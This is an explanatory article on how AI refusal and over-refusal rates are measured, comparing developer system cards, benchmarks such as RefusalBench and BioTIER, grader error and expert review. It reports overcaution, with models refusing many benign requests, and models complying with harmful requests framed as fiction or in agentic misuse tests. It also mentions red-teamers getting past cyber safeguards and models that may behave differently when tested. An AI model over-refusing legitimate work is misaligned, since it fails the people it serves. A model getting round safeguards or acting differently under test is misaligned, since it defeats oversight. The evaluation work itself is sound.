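A model trained mainly to refuse has to classify each request as harmful or harmless, then decline or help. This works for openly malicious requests, but less well when the same question could come from a toxicology student or a poisoner, because declining fails the student and answering in full may help the poisoner.

With GPT-5, OpenAI adopted a different training approach, which the *GPT-5 System Card* calls safe completions. It trains the model to give as much help as the safety policy allows. For example, the model might explain in general terms how a pesticide affects the body but leave out details that would help someone use it as a poison.

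A simple refusal rate would count both that careful answer and a reckless one as compliance. OpenAI instead scores whether the output is unsafe. The main measure in the GPT-5.6 card is the share of outputs that OpenAI's policies do not prohibit. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls this measure the safe completion rate and includes the model's actions as well as its words. Anthropic's harmless response rate also gives credit for safe answers that aren't refusals.

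Refusals still count as safe, so a model that declined everything would again score 100%. OpenAI therefore plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning Astra does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. OpenAI also finds Astra less likely to add excessive or judgmental warnings, which refusal rates don't measure.

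The GPT-6 results for biology are less favorable. OpenAI tested the models on severe requests, dual-use requests (which could serve either research or harm) and benign requests. The figures are for the models alone, without the full set of production safeguards.

| Model | Safe answers, severe | Safe answers, dual-use | Over-refusals, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
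| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 4.2% |

Astra does better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in every column. It gives far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol but declines twice as many benign requests, so OpenAI's claim of a Pareto improvement doesn't hold for this test, though it could still be true of OpenAI's broader one. Of the three GPT-6 models, Luna is the smallest and cheapest and has the highest over-refusal rate. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

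SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found a similar trade-off when it tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 82.9% is compatible with the 99.8% in the table because SecureBio chose its own requests and counted refusals, including answers that a jury of models judged to contain nothing of substance. OpenAI would count a safe but partly helpful answer as a success, while SecureBio would count it as a missed refusal. SecureBio had noted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that non-refusals can vary a lot in risk.

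### What xAI and Google report

xAI, the developer of Grok, reports the share of harmful requests that the model answers, so lower is better. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives an "answer rate" of 7% or 5%, depending on the version of the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls the measure a "violation rate" and gives it as 0.00. Both cards reuse the harmful requests that xAI wrote for Grok 4. There are several thousand of them in six languages, and a separate model decides whether Grok helped or refused.

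xAI rounds to two decimal places, so a rate of 0.00 could still include some requests that Grok 4.20 helped with. With 3,000 requests, for example, it could have answered as many as 14. More importantly, xAI gives no over-refusal rate, although it writes that it trains Grok to avoid over-refusing sensitive questions. The improvement since Grok 4.1 could therefore have come from better judgement, more refusals of every kind, or both.

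The zero also applies only to single chat messages. The same document reports a violation rate of 30% for Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, for models that act as agents. Grok 4.1 had scored 14% and 4%. The document also reports a separate automated audit, which uses detailed scenarios to pressure the model and in which Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat cases.

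Google reports changes from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists a change of +0.10% in text safety from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which means a small rise in violations that Google labels "non-egregious". It also describes unjustified refusals as low. Without a starting level, the change is hard to interpret. A rise in violations from 0.1% to 0.2% would double their number, while a rise from 20.0% to 20.1% would make almost no difference.

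The comparisons also become hard to follow over several releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card compares that model with Gemini 3.6 Flash and finds similar safety, again with few unjustified refusals. The company's *Model cards* page lists four Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026, followed by Gemini 4 Argon in October. If each card compares a model only with the previous one, readers have to add up the changes to see whether safety has drifted over the year, and they could easily miss small declines.

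### Why the developers' figures can't be ranked

Refusal rates from different developers are not directly comparable, because each developer wrote its own requests and some sets are deliberately much harder than others. Opus 5's 98.54% on claude.ai, Astra's 99.8% on severe biology requests and Grok 4.20's apparent 100% therefore don't show that Grok is the safest.

The developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. xAI trains Grok to decline requests with "a clear intent to violate the law". Anthropic's test includes conversations about disordered eating, where the danger is to the user, who may have no illegal purpose. An answer that Anthropic marks as harmful might therefore not break xAI's rules. A narrow policy makes a high score easier to get, because the harmful set leaves out borderline requests.

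Running the same public benchmark on every model removes some of these differences, though the models may still have different system prompts and safeguards around them. Developers would also have to agree on what to count. In its simulated mental health conversations for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported the share of the model's messages that broke no safety policy, whereas Anthropic counts whole conversations. If a model writes ten replies in each conversation, and each reply independently has a 3.6% chance of being unsafe, the model scores 96.4% by OpenAI's method and 0.964¹⁰, or about 69%, by Anthropic's.

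## How accurate refusal rates are

Two refusal rates for the same model can differ widely even when one developer publishes both. Anthropic found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused 1.7% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 11.0% of the harmless prompts it took from WildChat. Neither figure is a mistake, since a refusal rate depends on which prompts the tester chose and how many, what the tester counted as a refusal, and how well the grader applied that definition.

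### The choice of prompts

XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's edition has 450 prompts, which pair such requests with unsafe lookalikes. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 declined to harm "any living being, including a Python process" (quoted in Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*).

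Which of two models seems less overcautious can depend on whether they are tested on XSTest or WildChat, because XSTest prompts are meant to catch a model out, whereas people wrote the WildChat prompts for their own purposes. Claude 3 Haiku refused 33.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts, almost twenty times the rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On WildChat, Haiku refused only 6.6%, the lowest rate of the four Claude models that Anthropic compared, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

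OR-Bench is a much larger public set, with about 80,000 prompts, most of them harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Al Hasan and Biswas ran it and XSTest on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but 1.6% of those in XSTest. Teuken, a European model, refused 4.6% in OR-Bench and 11.1% in XSTest. The two models rank in opposite order on the two sets, and the gaps are well outside the margins of error.

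A model's average refusal rate can also obscure poor performance on a particular subject. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. An earlier model in the family, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who simply said they were proud to be Jewish.

The system prompt can affect a model's refusal rate as much as the prompt itself does. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology research prompts in May 2026. In a side experiment, five of the models received 36 of the prompts under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three.

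### What counts as a refusal

The main part of RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same protein-design task for different proteins. The benign prompt is about an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt is about a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use prompt is about a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of grader models sorted the answers into five classes.

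| Class of answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Full help | 52.8% |
| Partial help, with caveats | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a different question | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| No usable response | 1.3% |

The refusal rate for the same set of model answers depends on what counts as a refusal. It is 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, 31.5% if unusable responses also count, and 47.3% if partial help counts too.

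The definition of refusal can matter far more for a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts directly or indirectly. It gave partial help on another 64.3%, and under the broadest definition its refusal rate would be about 84%.

Weidener and colleagues use two definitions of refusal. They count direct refusals and unusable responses in their methods section, but direct and indirect refusals in their results. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on the dual-use prompts is 31.0% under one definition and 42.1% under the other. The refusals they list by tier add up to an overall rate of 31.8%, which matches none of their three headline rates. They also give the range across models as 0.1% to 94.6% in one passage and 0.6% to 94.9% in another. These inconsistencies don't affect their main conclusions, but anyone comparing RefusalBench with another test has to check which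 definition a figure uses.

The order of the models is much more stable. Weidener and colleagues ranked them with and without partial answers, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997.

The best definition of refusal depends on how the refusal rate will be used. For a biologist whose software stops when a model returns nothing, an empty response is the same problem as a refusal. For safety, partial help is hard to classify because the model may or may not have left out the dangerous part. Nine models often gave partial help on dual-use prompts, and only 32.4% of those answers cited a safety concern. The caveats in the rest may have had nothing to do with preventing harm.

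### Where graders go wrong

Graders are much better at recognising refusals than at recognising harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two grader models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, each label more than 7 million answers. The two graders' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, where 1 is perfect. Their harmful compliance rates (the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe answer) had a correlation of only 0.356.

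A model's measured harmful compliance rate can depend heavily on the grader. On ToxiGen, two graders gave Llama 3.1 8B similar over-refusal rates (8.6% and 8.7%), but their harmful compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%, the second about ten times as high as the first.

The graders disagreed mostly about answers that began with a disclaimer or helped only indirectly. Models trained to give as much safe help as possible probably produce many such answers, so the move away from flat refusals may have made grading harder.

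To find out which grader was more reliable, one of the researchers read 50 XSTest answers on which the graders had disagreed. The reader reportedly agreed with Llama on 47 and with Qwen on 41. These figures can't both be right as described, because the reader could agree with at most one grader on each answer, and the counts add up to 88. The reader may have checked only whether each grader was right to call the answer safe, which would be true of both a refusal and a harmless reply. In any case, the check is weak evidence for preferring Llama.

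A high rate of agreement with people can be just as misleading. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) studied how models respond to users who want to gain power or take it from someone else. Five people checked the grader on 60 answers, with three labelling each answer. The majority label was "harmful" for 6 answers, while the grader marked none as harmful. The grader therefore matched the majority on 90% of the answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero.

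People also found it hard to agree on harm, with a kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.62 for refusal. Martorell and colleagues rightly left the harm labels out of their results. Without the human check, they would have had a seemingly reliable harm rate of zero.

The grader did better on refusals, where it agreed with the majority on 88% of answers and kappa was 0.77. Even so, it classed 16.0% of a set of 2,880 answers as refusals, while another grader, GPT-5.4 nano, classed 12.0% of them as refusals. Comparisons depended less on the grader. Martorell and colleagues looked at how refusals of one type of request changed with the nationalities in it, or when the user was an AI agent, and both graders found a change in the same direction in 71 of 75 comparisons.

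### Correcting a rate for grader error

If a tester knows how often the grader is wrong, it is possible to correct the rate. A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. The observed rate combines the harmful answers it catches with its false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

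Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Claude Opus 5's harmless response rate on the API was 96.34%, so the grader marked 3.66% of its answers as harmful. Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful answers. If it also marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is (0.0366 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 3.4%. If it marks 3% of harmless answers as harmful, the true rate is (0.0366 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 0.9%.

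A two-point drop in specificity therefore cuts the estimate by almost three quarters, because harmless answers vastly outnumber harmful ones. At 97% specificity, 10,000 answers would include about 86 harmful ones, of which the grader would catch 69. It would also wrongly flag about 297 harmless ones, so more than four in five of the answers it flagged would be fine. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 99%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 95% only lowers the estimated true rate from 4.5% to 2.8%.

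Other models' results on the same test can narrow the possibilities. The grader marked 2.54% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers as harmful. With a specificity of 97%, false alarms alone would have produced about 3%. So if the grader is equally accurate on both models, its specificity must be at least about 97.5%, and Opus 5's true rate of harmful answers must be at least about 1.4%.

If a grader is equally accurate on two models, correcting for its errors can't change which model has the higher refusal rate. But one model's style may lead the grader to make more errors, for instance if that model adds more caveats, and then even the order could be wrong.

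Measuring specificity takes a lot of human reading. If the true specificity is about 98%, people would have to label around 750 harmless answers to estimate it to within one percentage point. A check on 60 answers is far too small for rates this low.

The checked answers also have to resemble the full set. Martorell and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 84% for refusals. Putting those figures and the 16.0% refusal rate into the formula gives a true rate of exactly zero, which is absurd. This happens because they picked the 60 answers so that a grader had marked half of them as refusals, which made false alarms far more common in the check than in the full set.

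It is better in this case to work from the grader's verdicts. The published percentages imply that the grader called 31 of the 60 answers refusals and people agreed on 26. Of the 29 answers it passed, people called 2 refusals. If the same proportions hold in the full set, the true refusal rate is

0.16 × 26/31 + 0.84 × 2/29 ≈ 19%

This estimate is rough, since much of it rests on the 2 refusals that the grader missed. But the grader probably missed refusals about as often as it wrongly counted other responses as refusals, or more often.

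### How many prompts there really are

A model with a perfect score on a small test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest plausible failure rate after a perfect score, about 3/*n*.

For *n* = 150, the limit is about 2%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* subset has 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts, so a model with a perfect score on it could still refuse one harmless request in fifty, or fail to refuse one toxic request in fifty. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts in each set.

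The calculation assumes that every test is independent, but repeated trials of the same prompt are not. RefusalBench includes 15 openly harmful prompts that every model should refuse, with five trials of each. Seven models refused in all 75 trials. For each of these models, Weidener and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 95.1%, calculated as if the 75 trials were independent.

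If a model always gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt again, the four extra trials add nothing. A common adjustment for repeated trials is

effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of trials per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between trials of the same prompt. With a correlation of 1, the 75 trials are worth 15, and the interval goes down to about 80%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 25, and it goes down to about 87%. Even that may be generous, because the researchers generated the 15 prompts from only eight templates.

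Comparisons between developers have a similar problem. In RefusalBench, the odds of a refusal (the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers) were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest, after adjusting for the task and the level of risk. Treating prompts as the independent units gives a 95% interval of 15 to 30. But the comparison is between four Anthropic models and 14 others, and treating models as the units widens the interval to between 6 and 78, which Weidener and colleagues call the honest answer. Anthropic's models clearly had higher odds of refusing, but how much higher is very uncertain.

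None of these intervals allows for models that recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### Refusing the right prompts

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often models over-refuse and how often they give harmful answers (r = −0.03), which gives testers little basis for inferring one rate from the other. With only 21 models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so there could still be a moderate link in either direction.

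OR-Bench, by contrast, compared 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. OR-Bench counts refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, and a model can answer a toxic prompt safely without refusing it.

Since neither error reliably stands in for the other, testers need to measure both. Youden's J, a statistic also used for medical tests, combines them:

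*J* = share of risky prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every risky prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses all prompts or none. The table gives results for some of the RefusalBench models. In the last column, the 15 openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones.

| Model | Refused, all tiers | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | *J*, dual-use | *J*, openly harmful |
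|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
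| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts, but it refused benign ones almost as often as dual-use ones, so its *J* is close to zero. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but first by *J*. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, and most of the increase came from benign prompts.

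Grok ranks first in the table, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.11, which is smaller than the margin of error of roughly 0.18 if each prompt counts as one test. *J* also treats refusing benign prompts and answering dual-use prompts as equally bad. Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts but answered none of the dual-use prompts, whereas Grok answered almost a fifth of the dual-use prompts. If those answers could contribute to a catastrophe, a developer might reasonably prefer Sonnet.

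But it isn't clear that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. They describe legitimate research, and someone working on a dangerous toxin could be developing a treatment for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered most of the dual-use prompts at least in part but refused 96% of the trials with openly harmful prompts. Its *J* is 0.13 if it should refuse the dual-use prompts and 0.92 if it should refuse only the openly harmful ones. The low score therefore reflects a disagreement about which prompts to refuse more than an inability to recognise danger.

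### The model or the filter

A refusal that reaches the user may not have come from the model. For the 15 openly harmful prompts, all refusals from Anthropic's models were returned as content-filter blocks. In the main test, 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from those models (99.8%) had the same safety-policy reason code. Weidener and colleagues conclude that RefusalBench measures Anthropic's access path, which is everything between the user and the model, rather than the trained model alone.

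There is good evidence that a filter was involved. The uniform reason code adds less to that evidence than it seems to, because the researchers assigned it automatically to at least some blocked responses. They also could not tell whether the model would have refused anyway if the filter had let the prompt through. Distinguishing the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals would require access to the model without the filter, which Anthropic has and outside researchers generally do not.

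The distinction makes no practical difference to a biologist using the API, but it matters a great deal when comparing RefusalBench's results with Anthropic's. RefusalBench found that Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign biology prompts, while Anthropic typically reports over-refusal rates below 1%. Both could be accurate, because Anthropic's tests cover many subjects and leave out the real-time checks.

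### Matched pairs with detailed marking

A tester can avoid some of these problems by designing the prompts and the marking together. Experienced red-teamers wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime for Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark. Each has a benign counterpart on a similar topic. For instance, the adversarial prompt might ask how to repeat a crime and the benign one might ask about its history. If a model refuses both, it is probably reacting to the topic.

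Experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt to establish whether an answer contains usable information. Three grader models answer the questions by majority vote. An answer's risk score is the percentage of questions with a "yes", and a model's overall score is the average of these scores. The questions leave graders much less room for interpretation than a general instruction to look for harm, and the scores can show whether an answer is slightly helpful or very helpful.

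Most of the named models on the leaderboard date from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74.4 and refused 0.5% of the benign prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0 but refused 21.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over-refusal rates on XSTest and WildChat were lower, at 1.7% and 11.0%, although Scale AI may have tested a later version of the model.

The average score doesn't show how the risk is distributed. A score of 20 could mean that one answer in five is fully harmful and the rest are harmless, or that every answer contains a fifth of the content the questions cover. The first case is much more useful to a criminal. The three graders (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are also a concern because they are on the leaderboard. RefusalBench reduced this concern by never letting a model grade answers from another model by the same developer.

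### Tiers of risk

Sorting prompts into more than two levels lets researchers test whether a model starts refusing at the right level. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) did this for biology in *BioTIER*. Most of them work at SecureBio, the biosecurity group that tested OpenAI's models. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval in three rounds of review.

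The highest-risk tier has 249 prompts about a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a model should refuse these for all ordinary users. Another 149 prompts concern research that has serious scientific uses but could be misused, and a model might answer them for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them for anyone.

Under these tiers, the ideal refusal rate depends on the user. A perfect model would refuse 398 of the 542 prompts (73%) if they came from a member of the public and 249 (46%) if they came from a verified scientist. A lower overall refusal rate is therefore not better or worse in itself.

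BioTIER and RefusalBench define risk differently. RefusalBench uses official lists to assign tiers, based only on the protein and the organism it comes from. Anyone can reproduce the sorting, but a crude filter that looked up names on those lists could get a perfect *J*. BioTIER's harmless tier deliberately includes general or common-knowledge questions about dangerous agents, so the same filter would refuse prompts that it should let through. However, BioTIER's tiers depend on expert judgement, and another group of experts might sort the prompts differently.

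BioTIER is also limited by its sample size, since a model that answered all 144 harmless prompts could still be refusing about 2% of such requests. It tests only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone do harm. For that reason, Marshall and colleagues consider uplift trials a necessary complement.

### One score for safety

On December 1, 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines both kinds of error in one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five tests, which include versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score is a refusal-weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the first.

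Consider a hypothetical average that gives correct refusals of harmful requests twice the weight of answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 99% of harmless ones scores (2 × 90 + 99) / 3 = 93. A model that refuses 99% and answers 81% also scores 93. With equal weights, which would give the same ranking as Youden's J, the first model would score 94.5 and the second 90. The right weight can't be determined from the tests alone, because it depends on how bad the harms are compared with turning people away.

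Artificial Analysis avoids much of the argument about what a model should refuse by including only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where a lot depends on context. This makes the labels more reliable, but the index provides little information about borderline requests, where RefusalBench found the largest differences between developers.

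The index also tests models under different conditions, using developers' own services for proprietary models but running open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This gives a fair picture of what a determined criminal could use, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but it is a poor guide for a company that would add its own classifier to a product built on an open-weight model.

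## Expert review of answers and transcripts

Artificial Analysis left most borderline requests out of its Safety Index because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. Developers can't keep such requests out of their products, so they ask specialists to judge what the right response is.

Specialists grade what participants produce in uplift trials. They also write test conversations and marking criteria, read transcripts of finished tests, probe models freely in their own field, and advise on whether a model is near a capability threshold.

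### Writing the tests

An expert can write a test without using the model. A toxicologist preparing the parent's pesticide question might award an answer 10 points for sending the parent to a poison centre and take off 10 for giving a dose that ignores the concentrate.

OpenAI uses this kind of marking in MentalHealthBench, a public benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) credits more than 80 licensed mental health experts and says most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two experts independently wrote criteria for each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. Just over half the conversations are not acute, and 28.3% are emergencies.

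OpenAI generated four answers per model, presumably to every conversation, and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade them. That would make 4,860 graded answers per model with no further work from the experts. Diario TI cautions that the same company designed the test, chose the grader and published the results. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), now includes the benchmark among its health tests.

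Doctors wrote the conversations for HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of how well models help clinicians. About a third of the examples come from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 64.7.

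These scores don't show that the models are safer than doctors. The marking scheme gives points for covering everything its writers thought of, so a good doctor may lose points by leaving out something a colleague considered important. Long answers also have more chances to score, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score by 3.5 points.

On the older HealthBench, Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. OpenAI believes this test is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistent marking hides any further improvement.

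### Reading the transcripts

Anthropic's policy experts, who are employees, read the full conversations from the company's own tests. For Claude Opus 5, they described how its behaviour differed from that of Opus 4.8, using themes and examples instead of a score.

Some differences between models don't show up in the percentages. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both gave harmless responses to 99.28% of single messages about suicide and self-harm on the API. But the Anthropic experts found that Opus 5 was less likely to promise a distressed user that it would always be available, and kept more closely to what users said about their own experience. They also found that Opus 5 sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help.

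The readers also helped to explain the lower overall score, which Anthropic attributes mainly to excess detail about illegal drugs and disordered eating. The published figures only partly support that explanation. Opus 5 scored 0.8 points below Opus 4.8 on disordered eating, compared with 1.1 points below across all subjects, so disordered eating accounts for less of the gap than its share of the prompts would suggest. Illegal drugs may account for much of the rest, but Anthropic gives no separate figure for them.

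Anthropic doesn't score longer conversations about disordered eating, so expert review is the only evidence on them. The reviewers noticed that Opus 5 more often calculated calorie totals and body mass index to convince users that they were eating too little. Eating disorder specialists advise against drawing attention to such numbers. A grader looking for dangerous information might well have passed these answers, because an online calculator would give users most of the same information.

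In several policy areas, the failures were concentrated in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Developers can act on that finding, whereas a failure rate shows only the size of the problem. In conversations about child safety, the readers similarly found that Opus 5 accepted claims of good intentions too readily, though it refused once bad intent became clear.

Transluce, an outside research organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar weakness in other models. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users in a mental health crisis. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. This makes it less likely that the weakness Anthropic's readers saw was just a product of their own test.

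Anthropic doesn't say how many people read the transcripts, how many transcripts they read, or whether two people ever read the same one. When it writes that Opus 5 did something "more often", we can't tell whether that means twice as often or a few extra cases.

### Probing a model freely

The developer pays red-teamers with professional knowledge for a set amount of time and gives them access to the model and often a goal.

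For Opus 5, Anthropic gave contracted testers an earlier snapshot of the model with its cyber safeguards on, and the same example tasks it had used for Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and got the model to complete one task, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work readily on other tasks. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and didn't get the model to complete any.

The shorter test adds little reassurance. If testers succeeded on average once per 100 hours, they would find nothing in a 16-hour test about 85% of the time. Reporting the hours at least lets readers make this calculation, which they couldn't do if told only that outside experts found no problem.

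Free probing can also reveal faults in the developer's rules. When outside red-teamers tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, they sometimes preferred the refusals of the older GPT-4o because those gave more explanation. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its policies could conflict with what the red-teamers considered the safer response, especially on health. In such cases, a grader that applies OpenAI's policy would mark the model as correct.

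### Advising on a threshold

Some capability thresholds are almost impossible to assess without experts because their definitions refer to expertise. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, depends on whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists in a well-resourced team. A test score can inform that judgement, but the assessor also has to know what such a specialist contributes.

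Outside experts can give written findings that state their limits. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early versions of Opus 5 to test for cyber capabilities as it saw fit. The institute tested the model on three simulated networks and concluded that the model could attack small, weakly secured business networks once it had gained access. The institute drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems and warned that its simulations had no active defenders.

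The institute also found that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5, while Anthropic ranked Opus 5 behind Mythos 5 in cyber capability in its summary. Both can be right, because Anthropic's tests put more weight on exploiting individual software flaws. Anthropic reproduced the institute's findings verbatim, so readers can compare the two.

### OpenAI's clinicians

In 2025, OpenAI combined several of these jobs in one project. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers, rated their safety or advised on the general approach.

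Psychiatrists and psychologists compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations. OpenAI also had graders compare the update with the previous GPT-5 on separate automated tests. The last column gives the fall in failures that the graders' scores imply.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians | Acceptable answers, graders | Fall in failures, graders |
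|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement in every row. The comparisons start from different models, which could explain some of the gap. The gap may also arise because OpenAI used its written guides to good behaviour both to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have improved more by the guides' standard than by a clinician's. OpenAI could find out by asking clinicians to rate the previous GPT-5 as well.

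The clinicians also disagreed with one another. They gave the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which kappa corrects for. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they called half of the answers undesirable, but 0.09 to 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable.

Random disagreement makes an improvement look smaller than it is. Two clinicians who each mislabel 15% of answers at random would agree about 75% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true rate of undesired answers fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction.

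That reasoning holds only if the clinicians are trying to apply the same standard and sometimes make mistakes. If their standards differ, there may be no single true rate to estimate.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, investigated which kind of disagreement experts have. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising on other examples. Each then independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

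The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means all of it does. Under the guidelines Jafari and colleagues used, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are excellent. The last column shows the results of the averaging formula explained below.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
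|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
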